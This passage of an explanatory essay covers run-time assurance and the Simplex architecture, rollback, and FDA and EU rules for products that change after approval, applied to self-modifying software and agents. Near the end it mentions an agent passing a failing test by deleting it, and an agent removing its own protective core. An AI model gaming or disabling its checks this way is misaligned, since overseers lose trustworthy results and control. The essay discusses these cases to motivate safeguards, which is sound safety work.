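A common protection was to run copies of the same software on several computers and use the majority's result. This makes upgrades harder. If one computer out of three gets a better program, the other two outvote it. If two get a program with a bug, their faulty result is used. The Simplex architecture lets the programs give different results, as long as the one in control keeps the machine within agreed limits. To demonstrate it, Sha and colleagues invited audiences to change the program that controlled an inverted pendulum while it was running. People could insert any bug into that program, and the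 control never got worse than before.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose there is a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without a proof. The system runs the fast one first, under three restrictions:

- It can rearrange the items in the list, but cannot add, delete or alter any. (Otherwise it could return an empty list, which counts as sorted.)
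- A simple check goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
- A timer limits how long it can take.

If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, so an agent could rewrite that program every hour.

Few tasks are so easy to check. A flight computer often cannot determine whether a command is the right one, but it can calculate whether a simpler controller could still recover afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight control software and a secondary controller based on that of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha had set out the general idea in a 2001 article, and Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a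 system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### The switching condition

Engineers call the broader approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the following rule for a Simplex system. Let *x* be the machine's current state, *u* the command from the complex controller, and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state *u* would lead to. Let *S* be a set of safe states in which the backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely.

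- If *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*, carry out *u*.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

Take a car that drives towards a wall at 25 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A state is safe if the car can still stop in time, which means that its distance *d* and speed *v* satisfy

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2 · 8)

At 25 metres per second, the car needs about 39.1 metres to stop. Suppose it is 42 metres from the wall and the complex controller commands it to keep the same speed. After the next tenth of a second the car would be 39.5 metres away, which is enough room to stop, so the system allows the command. One step later, the same command would leave the car only 37 metres from the wall, so the system rejects it and brakes. The car stops about 40 centimetres from the wall.

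The proof that this works is short. The machine starts in *S*. At each step, either the test has confirmed that the next state is in *S*, or the backup is in control and keeps the machine there. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. This is a large advantage for a machine that modifies itself. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system and should not replace all other evidence about the complex controller.

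In one rescue, in May 2016, the complex controller was a student pilot who passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continually predicts the path of its own rescue manoeuvre and takes over when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain.

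The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. A faulty navigation sensor might cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground, so the system stays off if equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can also switch it off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary rescue would probably make pilots do so.

### When the backup meets the unexpected

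The backup controller relies on a model of the machine, and the model can be wrong. If ice halves the car's braking power, the car needs 78 metres to stop, but the system still waits until it is 39.5 metres from the wall before braking.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) deals with part of this problem. Its design also measures how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model and hands control to the backup if the difference becomes too large. The backup can tolerate some damage, such as increased friction in a cart's wheels. But the designers have to know in advance the limits on the damage's effects, and the method assumes that the sensors, motors and backup software all work.

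Some machines have no good backup. A car can often stop, and an aircraft can circle, but no simple program can take over from an agent halfway through a complicated email negotiation. The core can then only stop the agent and call a person, who may not arrive in time.

### How much two barriers help

A fatal change, in the following calculation, is one that leaves a system unable to run or to modify itself. Suppose that 51% of changes are fatal, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, and that the checks miss 1% of those. (This 1% and the other rates below are only illustrations.) The chance that a given change is fatal and gets through is 0.51 × 0.01 = 0.0051. For 100 changes, the chance that at least one gets through is

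1 − (1 − 0.0051)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 40%

If rollback also fails 1% of the time, the chance of a permanent failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000051)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. The last column of the table adds the possibility that one change in 1,000 disables both the checks and the rollback.

| Number of changes | A fatal change gets through | Rollback then fails as well | A single change disables both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
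| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 5% | 63% |

The third column assumes that the checks and the rollback fail independently. If a single cause can make both fail, the risk can be far higher, even when that cause is rare. At 100 changes, the risk in the last column is about 19 times the risk in the third.

Such causes can be ordinary. A new version may fill the disk, so the tests cannot run and the old copy cannot be restored. It may also convert the stored data into a form the old version cannot read. For example, if the new login page has turned every counter into a list and the core then restores the old page, the old page crashes at the first failed login.

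For this reason Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the software that connects the two. One of his proposals is to build the simple part directly into a chip, so that faults in the operating system cannot affect it. The core can also test each rollback before release by running the new version on a copy of the data and then switching back. Neither precaution removes every common cause of failure. For example, the person who wrote both the tests and the monitor may have misunderstood the task.

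### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old software, but it cannot reverse what the new version has already done. If the new date routine reads 05/12/2026 as 12 May instead of 5 December and the program pays the supplier months early, restoring the old version will not get the money back. A designer can reduce such losses by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. For example, the core could hold each payment for a day during the first stages of release. This would not work for a system that has to act at once, such as a car's brakes.

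By the time somebody notices a fault, the new version may have processed a week of invoices, most of them correctly. The core can either restore last week's database and lose the correct work too, or keep the current one and leave someone to find the errors. Rolling back an agent's code can likewise leave behind stored notes that still shape its behaviour, as in Tallam's experiment.

Silent failures are worse because nothing triggers the rollback. The core might delete the old version after a month, even though the new one has misread dates since the first day. Keeping old versions for longer takes few resources, but the errors still accumulate until somebody checks for them.

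### How much to fix in place

A fixed core also limits how far a machine can improve. The hyperagents, for example, could not have corrected a poor test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and hope to make more of the system editable. They note that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, so designers can only choose where it lies.

The core can also fail, as with the health checks in the Amazon outage or the outdated scores in the experiments on permission checks. A machine that could edit its core might have repaired these faults, but it might also have removed the protection. For example, an agent that fails a test on French invoices can pass by reading the dates correctly or by deleting the test, and deleting it is easier.

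A core can change, as long as changes to it go through a stricter process, as they did for Milawa's proof checker. Sha and colleagues designed Simplex so that people could upgrade the architecture itself while it ran.

The parts of the core also differ in how often they need to change. The code that stores old versions, switches between them and enforces permissions has much the same job whatever the program does, so letting the machine rewrite it would bring little benefit. But tests have to keep up with new conditions. A reasonable compromise is to let the machine add tests but not remove or weaken them. A bad test could then block good changes, but a person could delete it later.

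### Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators face a similar choice when they approve a product that will later change. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its original application instead. The current guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

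The plan for a program that looks for tumours in scans might allow retraining for scanners of other makes, provided the new version reaches a stated accuracy. It could not allow the program to start diagnosing an unrelated disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. In *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, FDA officials said that plans are optional. They added that a change falls outside the plan if it misses the plan's performance criteria, and then usually needs a new application.

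In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA included changes that software makes automatically and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries for them. The plan works much like a fixed core, since changing it generally requires a new review. Another rule limits gradual drift when manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the version of the existing one from before any changes under that plan.

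The FDA recommends that these plans contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so they do not leave a machine free to respond to whatever its makers did not foresee. A plan to retrain for other makes of scanner can cover a scanner that nobody has built yet, but not a kind of repair that the manufacturer never thought of.

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and hiring software. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence what the system learns next.

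Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that stop learning before approval, but not models that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration drew the same distinction in its AI roadmap that year. Run-time assurance may help, and the standards organisation ASTM has published a standard for its use in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues see it as a near-term way to certify controllers that engineers cannot fully verify. A controller that keeps learning could in principle qualify too, but only for flights where a simple backup can always bring the aircraft to safety.
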